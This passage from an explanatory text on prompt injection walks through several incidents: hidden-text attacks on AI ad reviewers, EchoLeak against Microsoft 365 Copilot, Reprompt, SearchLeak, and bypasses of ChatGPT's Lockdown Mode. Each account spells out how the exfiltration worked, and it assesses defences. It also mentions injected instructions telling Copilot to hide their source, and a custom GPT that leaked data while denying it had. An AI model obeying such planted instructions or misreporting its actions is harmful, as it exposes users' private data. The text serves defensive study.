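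Sending the flagged items to people seems more reasonable. At two minutes each, reviewing 5,100 items would take 170 hours, or about a month for one full-time employee. Reviewing all one million would take more than 33,000 hours. But the employee would find only about one injection in every 50 items and, like a developer facing constant approval prompts, might soon stop looking carefully. The employee also has to see the passage that caused the flag, because someone who looks only at the normal page would miss the hidden text on the glasses page.

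A second automated check could reduce the number of items people have to review. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, only 25 of the 5,000 false alarms would remain, along with 98 of the 99 real injections. But two models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so the improvement would probably be smaller. The second check would help most if it used different evidence, such as the advertiser's payment history.

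Platforms can also respond to a flag without blocking the ad, for example by showing it to fewer people until someone reviews it. Some responses, such as charging scammers more, do little for the public, because people still see the ad if the scammer pays. AdExchanger (2025) summarises a Reuters investigation which found that Meta blocked relatively few advertisers who ran scams but charged many scam accounts higher prices.

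ICML could impose a severe penalty because its test produced almost no false alarms. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review by someone who had agreed not to use AI at one in 10,000. They kept it that low by searching for phrases they had planted rather than judging whether a review sounded like AI. But the test would miss anyone who found the hidden text or rewrote the model's review. An ad platform could similarly block ads automatically if they contain hidden text that tells an AI reviewer what to decide, and send less certain cases to a person.

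The 99% detection rate also applies only to a single attempt. If someone submitted 100 versions of an ad, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker may learn from each rejection. An attack revised in response to a defence is called an adaptive attack. A platform can make such attacks harder by counting rejected attempts against the account that made them. This works better if a banned advertiser can't open another account, so Google's checks on advertisers' identities support its filters.

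### Limiting what a fooled judge can do

Under the principle of least privilege, a judge should be able to return a verdict and do nothing else. It should also consider each ad separately, so that instructions in one can't affect the verdict on another. With these limits, an attacker who controls the judge can't steal data or take over a computer. They can still get their ad approved, which was the only purpose of the instructions on the glasses page.

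A fixed output format has a similar limitation. A judge that can answer only "approve", "reject" or "send to a person" can't pass the attacker's instructions to another model in a long explanation, but the attacker may still get it to answer "approve". As with the typed parameters in the previous section, the software can check whether an answer is valid but not whether it is right.

The platform can make a false approval less useful to an attacker by not letting it override other checks. If a rule has found a link to a known scam site, or a classifier has given the ad a high fraud score, the judge's approval should not release the ad. An attacker would then have to get past every check. However, the judge could no longer clear honest ads that another check has wrongly flagged, so more of them would have to wait for human review.

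Hidden text is easier to deal with if the platform examines the page as a visitor would see it. Software can open the page in a browser, take a screenshot and give the AI reviewer only that image. It can also compare the visible words with the text in the page's code. Honest pages contain hidden text too, such as closed menus and descriptions for blind users, so a large difference doesn't prove bad intent. A hidden passage addressed to an AI reviewer is much more suspicious. ICML's organisers thought their success rates might depend on how each model extracted text from the PDF, which suggests that the way a system reads a document matters.

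This check doesn't help when the manipulation is visible. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes a test in which researchers changed only a product's picture, and the share of the time AI shopping agents chose the product rose from 10% to almost 77%. That test involved shopping agents, but a judge that examines pictures could have the same weakness. A page can also change after it passes review, so the platform needs to check it again while the ad is running.

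Appeals help honest advertisers who were wrongly flagged. Google says it now handles appeals against suspensions 70% faster. A person or a different system should decide the appeal, because the same model reading the same page may well repeat its mistake. Scammers can file appeals too, so the text of an appeal is also untrusted content.

Appeals can't correct a false approval, because the scammer has no reason to appeal. The platform has to learn about the ad from people who saw it. Google says that its AI tools helped it act on four times as many user reports in 2025 as in the year before. These reports don't depend on the AI reviewer that the scammer fooled, but some will come from people who have already lost money.

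### Why use filters at all?

Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) argues that language models can't solve the root causes of prompt injection, and filters don't remove them either. Rony Utevsky, the Adversa researcher who attacked Grok, told The Register that filters usually inspect one piece of text at a time, while an agent with tools can combine several pieces into something harmful. Utevsky had not demonstrated an attack that split its instructions this way, but thought nothing ruled one out.

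For an assistant with access to private data, a miss rate of 1% may be too high, since one successful attack could expose a whole mailbox. An advertising platform, by contrast, has to accept material from strangers and review it. A missed scam can seriously harm the people who buy from it, but it doesn't give the scammer control of the platform, so reducing the number of scams that get through from 100 to one is worth a great deal. Filters are also cheap enough to run on every ad, and each attack they catch can help the platform recognise the next.

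Unit 42 recommends several layers of defence. Its parent company sells products that detect injected text, but the recommendation doesn't depend on them. On the glasses page, a fairly simple scanner could have flagged the hidden passages before any model read them. If the scanner had missed them all and the judge had approved the ad, a check on the seller or a customer's report could still have led the platform to remove it.

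## EchoLeak: one email and the private data in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A missed injection can do far more damage when the targeted assistant reads a company's private files. Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, and can look up the emails and documents its user is allowed to read. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that a stranger could make Copilot leak this material by sending an employee one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

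Aim Labs was the research team of the security company Aim Security. Aim Security later became part of Cato Networks, which found the flaws in Cursor's sandbox.

### How a stranger's email got in with the confidential files

A language model's training doesn't cover a company's contracts or what a colleague wrote yesterday. When someone asks a question, Copilot therefore searches for relevant material and adds it to the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* uses the term "grounding" and lists emails, files, chats and meetings among the sources.

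Suppose an employee asks Copilot what the company has agreed with a supplier. Copilot sends a search through Microsoft Graph, the service that connects Microsoft's office programs to a company's data. The search can cover the employee's mailbox, Teams chats, and files in OneDrive and SharePoint. Copilot puts the most relevant passages into the model's input along with the question, and the model writes an answer from both.

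The search respects the employee's permissions, so they can't use Copilot to read a manager's private files. But those permissions control who may read an item, regardless of who wrote it. A stranger's email is in the employee's own mailbox, so Copilot may retrieve it like any other message and include it in the same input as the confidential contract.

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe an attacker who had no account at the company and could not ask Copilot anything. The attacker only had to get a plain-text email past the spam filter to someone who occasionally used Copilot.

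They also needed Copilot to retrieve that email, without knowing what the employee would ask. Search systems of this kind often convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, though Microsoft has not published the details of Copilot's search. Aim Labs wrote a long email that covered many common workplace subjects, so that many different questions would each match some part of it. Ravia (2025) reports in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but doesn't say how often this worked.

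### LLM scope violation

After Copilot retrieved the email, the model followed an instruction in it to pick out the most sensitive information in the rest of the input. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from untrusted content make a model use trusted data in its input without the user's explicit consent. It is a form of indirect prompt injection and another case of Hardy's confused deputy.

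Ravia argues that a narrower name can lead to better defences. Programmers had long known about buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Distinguishing one type, the stack overflow, helped them develop a specific protection against it. Similarly, a defender might look for outside text that refers to data beyond its own message, even if nobody can reliably recognise injections in general. But this would be hard with ordinary business mail, because a customer who writes "please send me the figures from last month's report" is also referring to data outside the email.

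Ravia says the attack could leak anything in the model's input, including the earlier conversation and any files Copilot had retrieved. Microsoft later described the flaw more modestly, saying that under certain conditions it could expose "limited data to which the victim already has access". The two descriptions are compatible, because the input contains only a small part of what an employee can read. An attacker could not have copied a whole mailbox with one answer, but Copilot selects material relevant to the employee's work, which may well include the figures or names that a competitor wants.

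### The injection classifier

Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA. According to its documentation, Copilot uses classifiers to detect and block such attacks at several points. Nakibly (2025), a Microsoft employee, explained that if the classifiers find an attack in retrieved material, Copilot should ignore the instructions. The company also offers outside developers a classifier called Prompt Shields, which it trained on known injection techniques in several languages.

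The classifier should have stopped EchoLeak before the model read the email. It failed because the researchers phrased the email as a message to the employee, with no mention of AI. Office workers receive instructions by email all day, so a classifier that blocked every message containing one would be useless. Ravia adds that there are few good collections of realistic injections for training a classifier.

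Microsoft (2025) calls this protection probabilistic, because it makes attacks less likely to succeed but can't catch them all. The company prefers what it calls deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. Copilot's other barriers were meant to work this way, by preventing the data from leaving.

### Links, images and the browser's list of sites

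Copilot could not send an email by itself, so the attacker needed another way to get the data out. A web address can contain extra text after the site's name. When someone opens the address, that text goes to the site's server, which normally records it. If Copilot writes a link to the attacker's site and includes a contract price in the address, anyone who clicks the link sends the attacker the price.

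Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers to prevent this. But the answers were in Markdown, a notation for formatting text, and Markdown has more than one way to write a link. The filter recognised the most common form but missed some others. An attacker could get a working link into Copilot's answer, though the employee still had to click it.

With an image, the attacker doesn't need the employee to click anything. A web page usually contains only the addresses of its pictures, and the browser requests each picture as soon as it displays the page. If the address includes stolen text, the request delivers that text to the attacker's server. There doesn't have to be a picture at the address, because the server receives the text before it replies. Reddy and Gujral say the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken image.

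Copilot was also supposed to remove external images from its answers, but its image filter had the same gap as its link filter.

The last barrier was Copilot's content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images and other material for a page. The list had about 30 entries, nearly all Microsoft services. When Copilot's answer contained an image on the attacker's own site, the browser refused to request it.

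The researchers then looked for an approved site that would pass the request on. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. They also found a Microsoft Teams service that needed no invitation. It would fetch material from an address supplied in the request, which could be on the attacker's server. The browser contacted only Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server.

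The fully automatic attack had to pass all these barriers. If the classifier had recognised the email, the model would not have received the instructions. A filter that handled all of Markdown would have removed both links and images, and a list without the Teams service would have stopped the automatic request. That last change alone would still have let the employee click on a link, because the policy on images doesn't control which links a person follows.

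The three barriers on the way out were ordinary software rules, so they did not depend on a model's judgement. Such rules block only what they cover, and these failed because each covered less than its designers intended. They missed some ways of writing a link and some things an approved site could do.

Ravia groups the link and image filters together and lists Copilot's naming of its sources as the fourth safeguard. The attacker's email included an instruction not to mention the email, so the employee would not have seen that a stranger's message had influenced the answer.

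### What "zero-click" meant

In Ravia's account, the email did nothing until the employee asked Copilot a question and the search retrieved it. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, less precisely describes Copilot as scanning a user's emails in the background, which could suggest that the attack began when the email arrived.

EchoLeak was zero-click because the employee didn't have to open the attacker's email or even know it existed. They only had to ask Copilot a question, which could be unrelated to the email. The attack on Cline's triage bot didn't require anyone to ask a question.

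Because the attack needed the user to ask Copilot a question, the attacker couldn't choose when the leak would happen or what other material Copilot would retrieve with the email. Someone who used Copilot only to improve the wording of letters might never have triggered the attack. But an attacker could easily have sent the email to hundreds of employees and waited.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click attack on a major AI application to cause concrete security damage. Willison (2025) calls it an extension of earlier attacks on other products and another case of the lethal trifecta. But according to Ravia, those earlier attacks either needed the user to direct the chatbot to the malicious material or strictly limited what the attacker could take.

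### Five months to a repair

Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, told Goldman that the team spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked. Aim discovered the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft tried to fix it in April but found related problems in May. Reddy and Gujral write that the flaw was completely fixed in May, while Gruss put the total delay at five months, which he considered very long. He attributed part of the delay to the time Microsoft's teams needed to learn about an unfamiliar kind of flaw.

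Aim waited for the full fix before publishing its research on 11 June, the day Microsoft announced the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Microsoft has not explained the fix in detail, but Reddy and Gujral mention changes that remove certain links and images from outside content.

Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) also includes a score of 7.5 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both judged that an attacker needed no account and that the loss of confidentiality could be high. Microsoft's score is higher because the company also judged that the flaw affected more than the vulnerable component and gave an attacker some ability to alter data.

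No one is known to have exploited EchoLeak. CISA recorded no exploitation as of 14 June 2025, Aim knew of no affected customers, and Microsoft told Goldman that it fixed the flaw before any customer was harmed. An employee would probably not have noticed an attack, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that none took place. Microsoft was in a better position to check because the requests passed through its own services, but it didn't explain in its statement to Goldman how it reached its conclusion.

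### Reprompt: a safeguard that worked once

In January 2026, Microsoft fixed a flaw that the security company Varonis had found in Copilot Personal, the consumer version, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). The attack began with a link instead of an email and did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Many AI assistants accept links that contain a question, and clicking one opens the assistant with the question already filled in. Copilot Personal also ran the question immediately, as if the user had typed it. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) shows how an attacker could put instructions in such a link. One click was enough to run them, because the link led to Microsoft's genuine website, where the victim was already signed in.

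Copilot leaked the data through the addresses of web pages it fetched. A safeguard could remove private information from an address before Copilot fetched it, but only on the first request. When the researchers had Copilot repeat the request, the private information went out unchanged. Varonis suspects that Microsoft limited the check to keep Copilot fast.

The attacker's server could also reply with new instructions based on what Copilot had just revealed, so examining the original link would not show what the attacker had eventually taken. This exchange continued even after the victim closed the page. Varonis describes no attacks by anyone else.

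### SearchLeak: another image, another Microsoft service

Varonis then found that a similar link worked against the business product. Copilot's Enterprise Search feature looks through a company's emails, meetings and files, and a link can supply the search terms. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that Copilot treated those terms as instructions. After the victim clicked the link once, Copilot could search their mailbox and write what it found into the address of an image.

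Microsoft had a protection for this too. When Copilot finished an answer, the application converted any image code in it into plain text, which the browser would display without requesting an image. But the browser showed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so the image code was briefly active and the browser sent its request before the protection took effect.

The content security policy still blocked images from the attacker's site, but it allowed Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which can look up a picture from an address that a user supplies. Bing's server fetched the address and so delivered the stolen text to the attacker. Bing was already on the list of approved sites that Ravia published in 2025.

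In the demonstration, the researchers stole the subject line of an email. Some services put login codes in subject lines. Varonis says the same method could reach calendar entries and any files the victim could search through Copilot.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, lists SearchLeak as CVE-2026-42824. Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw by then and recorded no exploitation. It rated the flaw critical but scored it only 6.5. This assessment differs from NIST's assessment of EchoLeak only in that SearchLeak needs some action from the user, which lowers the score by one point. Microsoft's scores for the two flaws are almost three points apart, although both let an outsider take company data through Copilot.

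### What came back after the EchoLeak repair

| | EchoLeak | Reprompt | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Copilot Personal | Microsoft 365 Copilot's Enterprise Search |
| Source of the instructions | Email | Link | Link |
| What the victim did | Asked Copilot a question | Clicked the link | Clicked the link |
| How data left | Image, through Teams | Web pages that Copilot fetched | Image, through Bing |
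| Gap in the protection | Missed some ways of writing links and images | Covered only the first request | Acted only on the finished answer |
| Fixed | By June 2025 | January 2026 | By June 2026 |

SearchLeak repeated the last part of EchoLeak almost exactly. The browser requested an image from an approved Microsoft service, and that service contacted the attacker. Microsoft (2025) had written in July that it tries to protect against the general class of each reported flaw, including variants. SearchLeak, discovered eleven months later, was a variant it had missed. Varonis now advises companies to review every approved site that fetches addresses on a user's behalf.

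With EchoLeak, Copilot could at least have detected that the instructions came from an outside email. With the other two, the instructions arrived where the user's own request belongs, so a classifier that inspects retrieved documents would have had no document to inspect. Labelling outside text would not have helped either if the application treated the instructions as the user's.

The click in these later one-click attacks gave the attacker more control than the zero-click EchoLeak did. EchoLeak could take only what was in Copilot's input when the employee asked a question, whereas a SearchLeak link specified what Copilot should look for and started the search as soon as it was clicked. Varonis points out that Reprompt, unlike EchoLeak, did not depend on the user typing a prompt. The links were also less likely to arouse suspicion than unfamiliar ones because they began with a Microsoft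 address, which many security tools would trust.

Varonis disclosed another link attack on the consumer version of Copilot on 18 August 2026. By the time of the research, a link normally only filled in the prompt, and the user had to press Enter to run it. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an undocumented setting that removed that step. The researchers learned about it from Copilot itself, by repeatedly asking why prompts could not run automatically. They could then take data from accounts the user had connected, such as Gmail. They also showed that a web page could plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory if the user asked Copilot to summarize the page.

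Microsoft scored that flaw, CVE-2026-24301, at 8.8 and reported a complete fix and no exploitation. Varonis had told Microsoft about it in December 2025, so this repair took even longer than the one for EchoLeak. Microsoft has noted that most major assistants accept prompts through links, so the weakness isn't limited to Copilot.

### Stopping retrieval, obedience or departure

EchoLeak could succeed only if Copilot retrieved the attacker's email, the model followed the instructions in it, and the data left the company. Reddy and Gujral propose several fixes, each of which blocks at least one of these steps.

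| Proposed repair | How it would work | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Internal sources by default | Copilot uses outside email only when the user asks for it | Retrieval |
| Filtering incoming text | Software removes suspected injections and outside links before the model reads the text | Retrieval |
| Marking outside text | Labels identify the text, and the system prompt forbids the model to obey it | Obedience |
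| Training and a second model | Developers train the model on attacks, and another model checks its input and output | Mainly obedience |
| Checking the answer | Software allows only safe formatting and approved links | Departure |
| A stricter browser policy | The browser may contact only the few sites the application needs | Departure |
| Signed image addresses | A company server fetches only images whose addresses the application has approved | Departure |
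| Asking the user | A person must agree before Copilot uses outside content or contacts an outside site | Retrieval or departure |
| Monitoring outgoing requests | Software looks for private data on its way out | Departure, if it also blocks the request |

Reddy and Gujral did not test any of this. One sentence in their paper refers to "our tests", but they state elsewhere that they ran no experiments. Their chart of which repair should stop which step also contradicts their text on internal-only retrieval. In the chart, they mark it as failing to stop zero-click theft, but in the text they write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. The text is more convincing, because an email that Copilot never retrieves can't influence the answer.

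Companies can now turn on a version of this repair. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a data-loss prevention rule that stops Copilot from using external email, including messages already in the mailbox. Microsoft's email security product can also block suspected injections before they reach the mailbox, but only for customers with the right subscription.

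The rule gives stronger protection because it doesn't depend on detecting an attack. How much inconvenience it causes depends on the job. An accountant who deals mostly with colleagues may hardly notice it, but a purchasing manager needs Copilot to read what suppliers have written. The rule would not have stopped SearchLeak, where the instructions came through a link and the stolen emails could all have been internal.

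A company can also limit the private data that Copilot retrieves. Microsoft lets customers label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them. An attacker who got past every other defence would then find less to steal, as long as employees had labelled the right files.

Marking outside text takes less effort, and it lets Copilot go on using the text. Microsoft's method, called Spotlighting, can put random markers around the text, insert a special character throughout it, or convert it into a code that the model can read. The system prompt then tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. Microsoft classes the method as probabilistic, meaning it isn't guaranteed to work. Ye and colleagues' finding that a model can give more weight to how a passage sounds than to its role tag is another reason for caution.

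Repairs that stop data from leaving protect against the widest range of attacks, because they still work after the model has followed the attacker's instructions. They could have stopped EchoLeak, SearchLeak and Reprompt, but they must cover every route by which data can leave. Signed image addresses would probably have blocked the images in EchoLeak and SearchLeak, since the model could not have produced a valid signature for an address it had just made up. They would not have stopped Reprompt, in which Copilot itself fetched the attacker's pages.

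Requiring the user's approval has a similar limit. Copilot in Outlook can draft a message, but a person has to send it, which Microsoft considers an effective protection against exfiltration. This prevents Copilot from emailing a contract to a stranger on its own. In EchoLeak, however, the data left in an image request, which browsers make constantly without asking the user. Asking users to approve every image would be impractical, so software has to either enforce a rule for outside images or block them all. Some products now let users shut off most outside requests with a single setting.

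## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode: limiting what can leave

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT is a setting of this kind. It restricts the connections through which private data could leave, because OpenAI assumes that an attack on the model may already have succeeded. It doesn't keep injected text away from the model or stop the model from following it. In the terms of Willison's lethal trifecta, ChatGPT keeps its access to private data and untrusted content but loses most of its ability to communicate externally.

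In June, Willison (2026) wrote that the setting "looks really good to me", mainly because ordinary software enforces it. An attacker therefore has no second model to fool. Five months later, the security company Check Point disclosed a way to get data out that the restrictions had not blocked.

### What the setting turns off

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only cached web pages, which are copies OpenAI has already stored. Reading a stored copy sends nothing to an attacker's server, so data can't leave as it did in the Reprompt attack. OpenAI says in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) that no live browsing request leaves its network. However, the stored copy may be out of date and may still contain an injection.

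OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists the other restrictions. ChatGPT may not display images in its ordinary answers or retrieve them from the web. Images were how data left Copilot in EchoLeak. Lockdown Mode turns off deep research, which compiles reports from many sources, and agent mode, which carries out tasks on websites. It also stops users from giving network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for documents and programs. ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, but users can still upload their own.

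The rules for connected apps, such as a mailbox or a calendar, are less clear. In June, the setting blocked all live access to these apps and all actions that changed something in them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*. OpenAI now says that on personal accounts the setting blocks such access and actions only when they conflict with its security protections, so users can't easily tell in advance what will work.

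Workplace administrators choose the apps. OpenAI advises them not to enable any app they don't trust, and not to let even a trusted app write anything where an attacker might see it. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to leak data, though it can supply the private data an attacker wants.

Lockdown Mode does not change ChatGPT's memory, file uploads or conversation sharing. It also does not affect any network access that developers have granted to Codex.

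### Who can use it, and what OpenAI promises

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, where administrators assign it to users. The company intended it for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said most users didn't need it. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves. Personal users turn it on in their security settings and can turn it off for a single chat.

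OpenAI now describes the protection more cautiously. In February, its help text described the setting as "deterministically preventing" requests that could carry data to an attacker, according to Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). By early June, the text described the setting only as limiting such requests. OpenAI now warns that data may still get out through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or newly discovered techniques.

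The setting also doesn't prevent harm that can occur without data leaving ChatGPT, as with the fraudulent invoice. If the purchasing manager uploaded a price list containing a hidden instruction to recommend that supplier, ChatGPT might still follow it.

### The popup that escaped

In February 2026, ChatGPT also gained a preview that displays a web page from its code. The code could come from anyone, so ChatGPT runs the page in a sandbox and controls its requests to outside sites. Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point found that a previewed page could open a popup window that neither the sandbox nor Lockdown Mode restricted.

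An attacker could exploit this flaw through a malicious prompt, a shared chat, or a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up with their own instructions). In the most serious demonstration summarised in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026), a malicious custom GPT sent a user's whole chat history to the attacker while the user talked to it.

That silent theft took place in ChatGPT Classic, a desktop app where a popup could open without a click. Check Point calls the theft zero-click, but the term fits less well than it did for EchoLeak because the victim had to choose to use the attacker's GPT. According to iGuRu.gr's *Κενό ασφαλείας στο ChatGPT* (2026), the underlying flaw also affected ChatGPT outside the desktop app, but the researchers demonstrated the silent theft only in the app.

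The browser was in some ways the easier target for spreading malware. The desktop app would not download a file until the user clicked, but a browser could start the download automatically, and a victim could open a shared chat there without a ChatGPT account. But the app's popup had ChatGPT's icon and a title chosen by the attacker, so a fake update looked genuine. The researchers could also sign the user out and show a false login page.

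Criminals were already exploiting people's trust in ChatGPT's web address. eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* (2026) describes a campaign, disclosed in May, that used real shared ChatGPT pages to promote fake OpenAI downloads. The campaign did not depend on the popup flaw.

On 18 September, OpenAI told Check Point that it had removed the permissions that let previews open such popups. Check Point confirmed that its technique no longer worked and published its findings on 5 November. Users didn't need to install anything. Duggan found no CVE for the flaw and no report that anyone had exploited it. Check Point doesn't say how long the flaw existed, but it can't have been much more than seven months, since the preview dates from February.

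### A different flaw in shared links

A week before Check Point's disclosure, the security company Parameter described another flaw involving the preview. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) explains how an attacker could publish a ChatGPT conversation and send someone the link. Opening it could run the attacker's code in the victim's browser as if the code were part of ChatGPT's website.

The code then had the same access as the signed-in victim. In tests between separate accounts, it opened a private conversation that the victim had never shared and sent part of it to the researchers' server. In the most reliable version, the victim had to open the link and click the preview button once, but in a later version opening the link was enough. The attack needed both the preview and the software that ChatGPT used to draw graphs.

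*Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that, according to Check Point, these were separate vulnerabilities in the same component. The popup flaw let content escape the preview's restrictions. The shared-link flaw let an attacker act as the victim throughout ChatGPT, for example by changing the account. The shared-link attack was not prompt injection in the strict sense, because the code was already in the shared conversation and the victim's ChatGPT didn't have to follow any instruction.

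Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October, a month after OpenAI had repaired the popups. OpenAI rated it at the highest severity and fixed it on 26 October. Parameter reports no use by real attackers, according to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026). The researchers received $5,000, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, thought "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw.

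### Why a rule outside the model still failed

Check Point didn't have to persuade the model to turn Lockdown Mode off, so Willison's reason for preferring rules that software enforces still holds. But this rule did not cover everything the preview could do.

Limiting what can leave is difficult partly because ChatGPT runs in two places. When it browses the web, the requests come from OpenAI's servers, where the company can block them all at one point. A preview runs in the user's own browser or app, which can contact an attacker's site directly. Those requests never pass through OpenAI's network, so the company has to restrict each thing the preview can do. It had restricted ordinary requests, which triggered a Lockdown Mode warning, but had missed one way of opening a popup.

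Data could also leak from OpenAI's own servers. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a gap in the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code. Programs there couldn't connect to the internet, but they could look up the network addresses of websites, and those lookups could carry data out. The researchers built a custom GPT that acted as a doctor. It leaked a patient's name and its own medical assessment, but when the user asked, ChatGPT replied that the uploaded data had not gone anywhere.

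OpenAI had already found the underlying problem on its own and finished fixing it on 20 February, a week after announcing Lockdown Mode. Check Point's account describes only demonstrations.

In September, Check Point reported that data could also pass from one ChatGPT user's account to another's through an internal service shared by their sessions. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes this as a research finding and says OpenAI has closed the route. A rule that covers only requests to outside websites could miss such a leak, because the data can reach a stranger's account without leaving OpenAI's systems.

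### Listing the exits

Anyone responsible for an assistant can look for such gaps by listing every way its output or activity could reach an outsider, along with the rule for each and the software that enforces it. The table lists these for Lockdown Mode on a personal account.

| Exit | How data could leave | What Lockdown Mode does |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests | In the address of a page ChatGPT fetches | Allows only cached pages |
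| Images | In the address of a picture | Limits display and retrieval from the web |
| Previews and Canvas | Code on the page contacts an outside site | Blocks network access for Canvas code; OpenAI closed the popup route separately |
| Links | The user clicks an address containing the data | Adds no listed restriction to ChatGPT's general protections |
| Connectors | In a live request to another service | Blocks requests that conflict with its protections |
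| Messages | An app sends or posts the data | Blocks actions that conflict with its protections |
| File downloads | In the request for the file | Blocks downloads for analysis |
| Memory | Into a later chat with fewer restrictions | Nothing |
| Shared conversations | Other people open the link | Nothing |
| Codex | Through network access the developer has granted | Nothing |

ChatGPT's memory is easy to overlook because it doesn't send data out itself. Tenable's *HackedGPT* explains that memory is on by default, can hold private information, and feeds into later conversations. If someone discusses a contract with Lockdown Mode on, then turns it off in a new chat to look something up, ChatGPT may still remember the contract's terms. An attacker could then try to extract them through a prompt injection on a live web page. This is an inference from how the features work, not a reported attack,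 but a user with highly sensitive material might reasonably turn memory off as well.

A list of features isn't detailed enough. Someone who tested the preview with an ordinary web request would have seen the warning and might have marked the preview as safe. The tester also has to try less obvious actions, such as opening windows or looking up a site's address. One way to test these is to put a harmless marker in a chat and check whether it arrives at a server the tester controls.

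Combinations of features matter too, as the graph and the preview showed. Ten features make 45 pairs, and each new feature adds more, so a vendor would have to automate much of this testing and repeat it whenever the product changes. OpenAI's published list still doesn't mention previews by name, though it includes Canvas, and Willison thinks previews are the latest version of Canvas.

### What users give up

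With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT "loses most of what makes its agent and research ...", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. The purchasing manager could still upload price lists and ask for a comparison, but she couldn't have ChatGPT check today's price on a supplier's website or place an order there.

The restrictions are this broad because software that only blocks connections can't tell a harmless price check from a request containing a company secret. Blocking more selectively would require tracking where the data in each request came from, as a design called CaMeL does.

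The case for keeping Lockdown Mode optional is that people's risks differ. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, says losing some features is worthwhile for people whose identity, work or data puts them at higher risk. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes and has connected no apps has little for an attacker to steal. If OpenAI turned on every restriction for everyone, many people would probably turn them all off the first time a search failed. OpenAI also labels some network features "Elevated Risk" so users can decide for themselves whether to use them.

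People have to know about prompt injection before they will look for a setting that limits it. Willison points out that Lockdown Mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt at data theft. Many ordinary users discuss their health, taxes and debts with ChatGPT. Anyone may try a malicious custom GPT, so an attacker who publishes one doesn't have to single out executives.

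A protective default is easiest to justify when the restriction barely inconveniences users. Few people would miss popups from a page preview, and OpenAI appears to have removed them for everyone, not only for people using Lockdown Mode. Live browsing is much harder to give up. OpenAI could restrict it by default only in chats that contain private files or material from a connected mailbox, though this would interrupt some legitimate work. Users currently decide for themselves, and someone may turn the protection off to check one fact online in a chat that already contains a confidential contract.

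## Injected text on the open web and the record of incidents

Whether an ordinary ChatGPT user needs Lockdown Mode depends partly on how likely they are to run into an attack. Researchers have found ways to attack most of the major assistants, but this doesn't show how many other people are trying. In 2026, three research teams published searches of the web for injected text, and OWASP compared experts' opinions about AI risks with a record of thousands of incidents.

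News about such figures often confuses four counts: injected texts, attempts to do harm, attempts that an AI system obeyed, and attempts that caused harm. Much injected text is harmless, and a harmful instruction has no effect unless an AI system reads and obeys it. Even then, the system may have no tool that could hurt anyone. The advertisement for military glasses belongs only in the first two counts, because nobody has shown that a reviewer obeyed it.

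### Three searches of the web

In April 2026, Thomas Brunner, Yu-Han Liu and Moni Pande of Google described a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. They first looked for phrases common in prompt injections. Most matches were harmless, because people who write about prompt injection quote examples of it. They then used Google's model Gemini to assess whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of its page, and people checked the results.

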